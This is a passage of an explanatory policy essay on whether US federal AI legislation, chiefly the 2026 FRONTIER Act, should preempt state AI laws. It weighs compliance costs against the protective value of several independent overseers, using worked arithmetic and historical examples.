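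*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt by Republicans that November. When that failed too, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Only Congress, a court, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it can displace a state law, so the order directs officials whom the president controls. It provides for court challenges and threatens to withhold federal funds, which Dunne calls a "stick" approach. It also tells the Commerce Department to list the state laws that the department considers onerous.

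Deployers can't rely on the order. If a rejected applicant brought a claim under the Illinois statute, the logistics company could not cite the order as a defence. Even in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined a lawsuit, enforcement paused only after a judge ordered it.

Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate use and deployment.

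A deployer would have kept all its duties under that draft but lost access to some information. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would have displaced California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. A bank choosing a model could then no longer have counted on seeing those summaries.

Brad Carson, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft bill turned a minimum standard into a maximum. LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

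Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The sponsors reworked the draft over seven weeks and narrowed its preemption of state law, according to their announcement on Capitol Releases. States could still regulate deployers through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law, so Colorado's explanation requirements and New York City's audit requirements would survive.

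The new ceiling covers less than the June draft's, but section 9 has no expiry date or delayed start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, most large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal safety framework, and in the meantime California might be unable to enforce its own requirement. That depends largely on whether "new" obligations include those already in force, which the bill leaves unclear. One supporter, quoted on Capitol Releases, asked the sponsors not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

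Other proposals would set a federal floor that states could exceed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Carson's group, joined Consumer Reports and other organisations in asking Senate leaders for binding standards of this kind. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors have not yet published the bill's text.

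### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard.

The FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

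A new majority in Congress would still have to compromise. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that AI legislation would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which Democrats don't have. Democrats who want a floor may therefore have to accept a partial ceiling to get any federal standard. Until they reach a deal, deployers should plan for the state laws they already face.

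### What one rule would save

Much of the cost of following several laws is fixed, because reading a statute takes a small firm about as long as a large one. Suppose keeping up with each state's AI law costs a company $25,000 a year. Ten states would cost $250,000, or 5% of revenue for a software vendor earning $5 million and 0.05% for one earning $500 million. If a single federal rule that cost $50,000 a year to follow replaced the state laws, the small vendor's cost would fall to 1% of revenue. Consistent with this, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that small firms became more likely to leave their industry when more agencies shared its regulation.

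A single rule is also clearer, because a company has one text to read and, in time, one line of court decisions interpreting it. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of differing rules.

Another argument for a national standard is democratic. If developers apply Illinois's audit rule to all their models, a legislature that Texans didn't elect affects the models Texans use. Texans would have a say in a national standard through the representatives they elect.

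However, the FRONTIER Act would do little for small firms. Its duties vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, and many apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. These companies can afford lawyers in three states. A small employer using a hiring tool would still face every state's rules. The small-firm argument therefore supports a single rule on uses such as hiring, which this bill doesn't offer.

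### What several rules protect

States can try different approaches and learn from the results. CSIS describes American states as laboratories in this sense, and Congress's June draft drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

But so far Congress has copied the states' texts before anyone could study their results. A ceiling passed next year could end Illinois's audit experiment before the first audits in 2028 produced any evidence. The FRONTIER Act would require its own yearly audits, but states could no longer test different versions of the requirement.

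Several overseers also protect the public if one of them is idle or too close to the industry. American mortgage lending lost some of that protection in 2004, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency ruled that many state laws, including those against predatory lending, did not apply to national banks. The economists Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar later compared national banks in states with and without such laws. Banks that the ruling had freed from state limits issued more loans with prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a loan early. Where those banks had a large share of the market, competing lenders also began offering riskier terms.

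That ruling removed state protections without replacing them with an equally strict federal rule, so it is closer to the 2025 moratorium than to the FRONTIER Act. State oversight did not reliably prevent bad lending either, since many of the worst mortgages of those years came from lenders that states were supposed to supervise.

### The arithmetic of a second check

The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in a 1969 article on redundancy in government. Engineers duplicate parts on purpose, though administrators usually treated duplication as waste. In Landau's example, a car has two brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, both fail only one time in a hundred.

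The same arithmetic applies to overseers. Suppose that 1,000 deployers have 500 faulty AI systems between them, and that each overseer misses 20% of the faults. If two overseers test separately, and a fault that escapes one is no more likely than any other to escape the second, they both miss:

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

If both rely on the same audit report, they miss the same faults, and the figure goes back up to 20%.

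| Arrangement | Share of faults missed | Faults missed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 20% | 100 |
| Two, relying on the same report | 20% | 100 |
| Two, sharing a report on half the systems | 12% | 60 |
| Two, testing separately | 4% | 20 |
| Three, testing separately | 0.8% | 4 |

Harmonisation can therefore save money by removing the second check. If each check costs a deployer $30,000, accepting one shared report saves $30 million across the 1,000 deployers but lets 80 more faults through, which is $375,000 saved per missed fault. The saving is worthwhile only if an undetected fault does less than $375,000 of harm. A third separate check would catch just 16 more faults, at almost $1.9 million each. On these figures, a second overseer can be worth the money for systems that could do serious harm, but five would be hard to justify.

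Adding a second overseer also increases false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 5% of sound systems, and their errors are independent, a deployer that needs both to agree will face a mistaken objection to about 9.75% of sound systems.

Independence between overseers is hard to achieve. Two overseers may hire auditors with the same training, use the same testing software or ask the same vendor for documents. They will then miss some of the same problems, even though they write separate reports.

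Overseers also respond to each other. The political scientist Michael Ting modelled this in a 2003 article on bureaucratic redundancy. Agencies in the model choose how hard to work, so each may relax because it expects another to do the job, and several can then achieve less than one. In the example above, if each overseer relaxed until it missed 45% of the faults, together they would miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, so the public would pay for two overseers but be no better protected than with one.

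Ting found that redundancy helps most when the agencies don't share the goals of the politicians who set them up, and is less useful if even one agency largely shares them. On that reasoning, state overseers matter more when the federal agency is reluctant to enforce the law.

The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue under some of its provisions, which would guard against federal inaction. However, a state's case would have to stop while the US Attorney General pursued the same violations, so the state could do little about a weak federal case until that case ended.

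For emergencies, by contrast, the bill would give authority to a single federal official. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would normally extend to fine-tuned versions. A bank whose customer assistant ran on such a model might lose it at once. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground, so there would be no second federal check if the Secretary missed the danger.

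### Sharing the forms but not the tests

Law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi recommended in a 2012 article that agencies sharing responsibility for a problem coordinate through duties to consult, written agreements and jointly written rules. Merging the agencies or their powers instead can lose expertise and is often politically impossible.

In 2010, for example, two US federal agencies with overlapping powers issued joint standards for cars' fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions. California, which could set its own limits with federal permission, agreed to treat cars that met the federal standards as meeting its own. Carmakers could then sell one fleet nationwide, and each agency kept its legal powers.

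AI overseers can share definitions, deadlines and reporting forms without missing any more faults, because they can still check separately whether a completed form is true. In the hiring example, a single explanation deadline for all the states would remove much of the inconsistency and almost none of the protection. Sharing test results is riskier, but overseers who do it could still retest a random sample of systems themselves. Retesting one in ten would cost an extra $3 million instead of $30 million. They would find only about eight of the 80 extra faults directly, but they would also learn how often the shared auditor was wrong.

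### Fixing the standard too soon

A single standard also exposes everyone to the same mistake or delay. Late technical standards, for example, held up the EU's high-risk rules in all 27 countries. New York City's and Illinois's hiring rules didn't depend on those standards, so they applied throughout that period.

Waiting may still have been better than writing poor standards into law. The American bank guidance on models lasted 15 years, and even its replacement leaves out generative AI. A national AI standard written in 2027 could become outdated much faster.

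The FRONTIER Act tries to allow for this by requiring yearly reviews of its rules on safety frameworks. But it defines a frontier model by the same threshold the states use, 10^26 computing operations, which officials could raise but not lower. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, those models would fall outside the federal duties. States could probably still require safety disclosures for them, because the bill's ceiling on state disclosure rules depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only frontier models. States might not be able to require incident reports, because that part of the ceiling refers to any AI model.

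Under the June draft, the ban on state laws would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, which would have forced lawmakers to reconsider whether the federal standard still worked. The July bill dropped the three-year limit.
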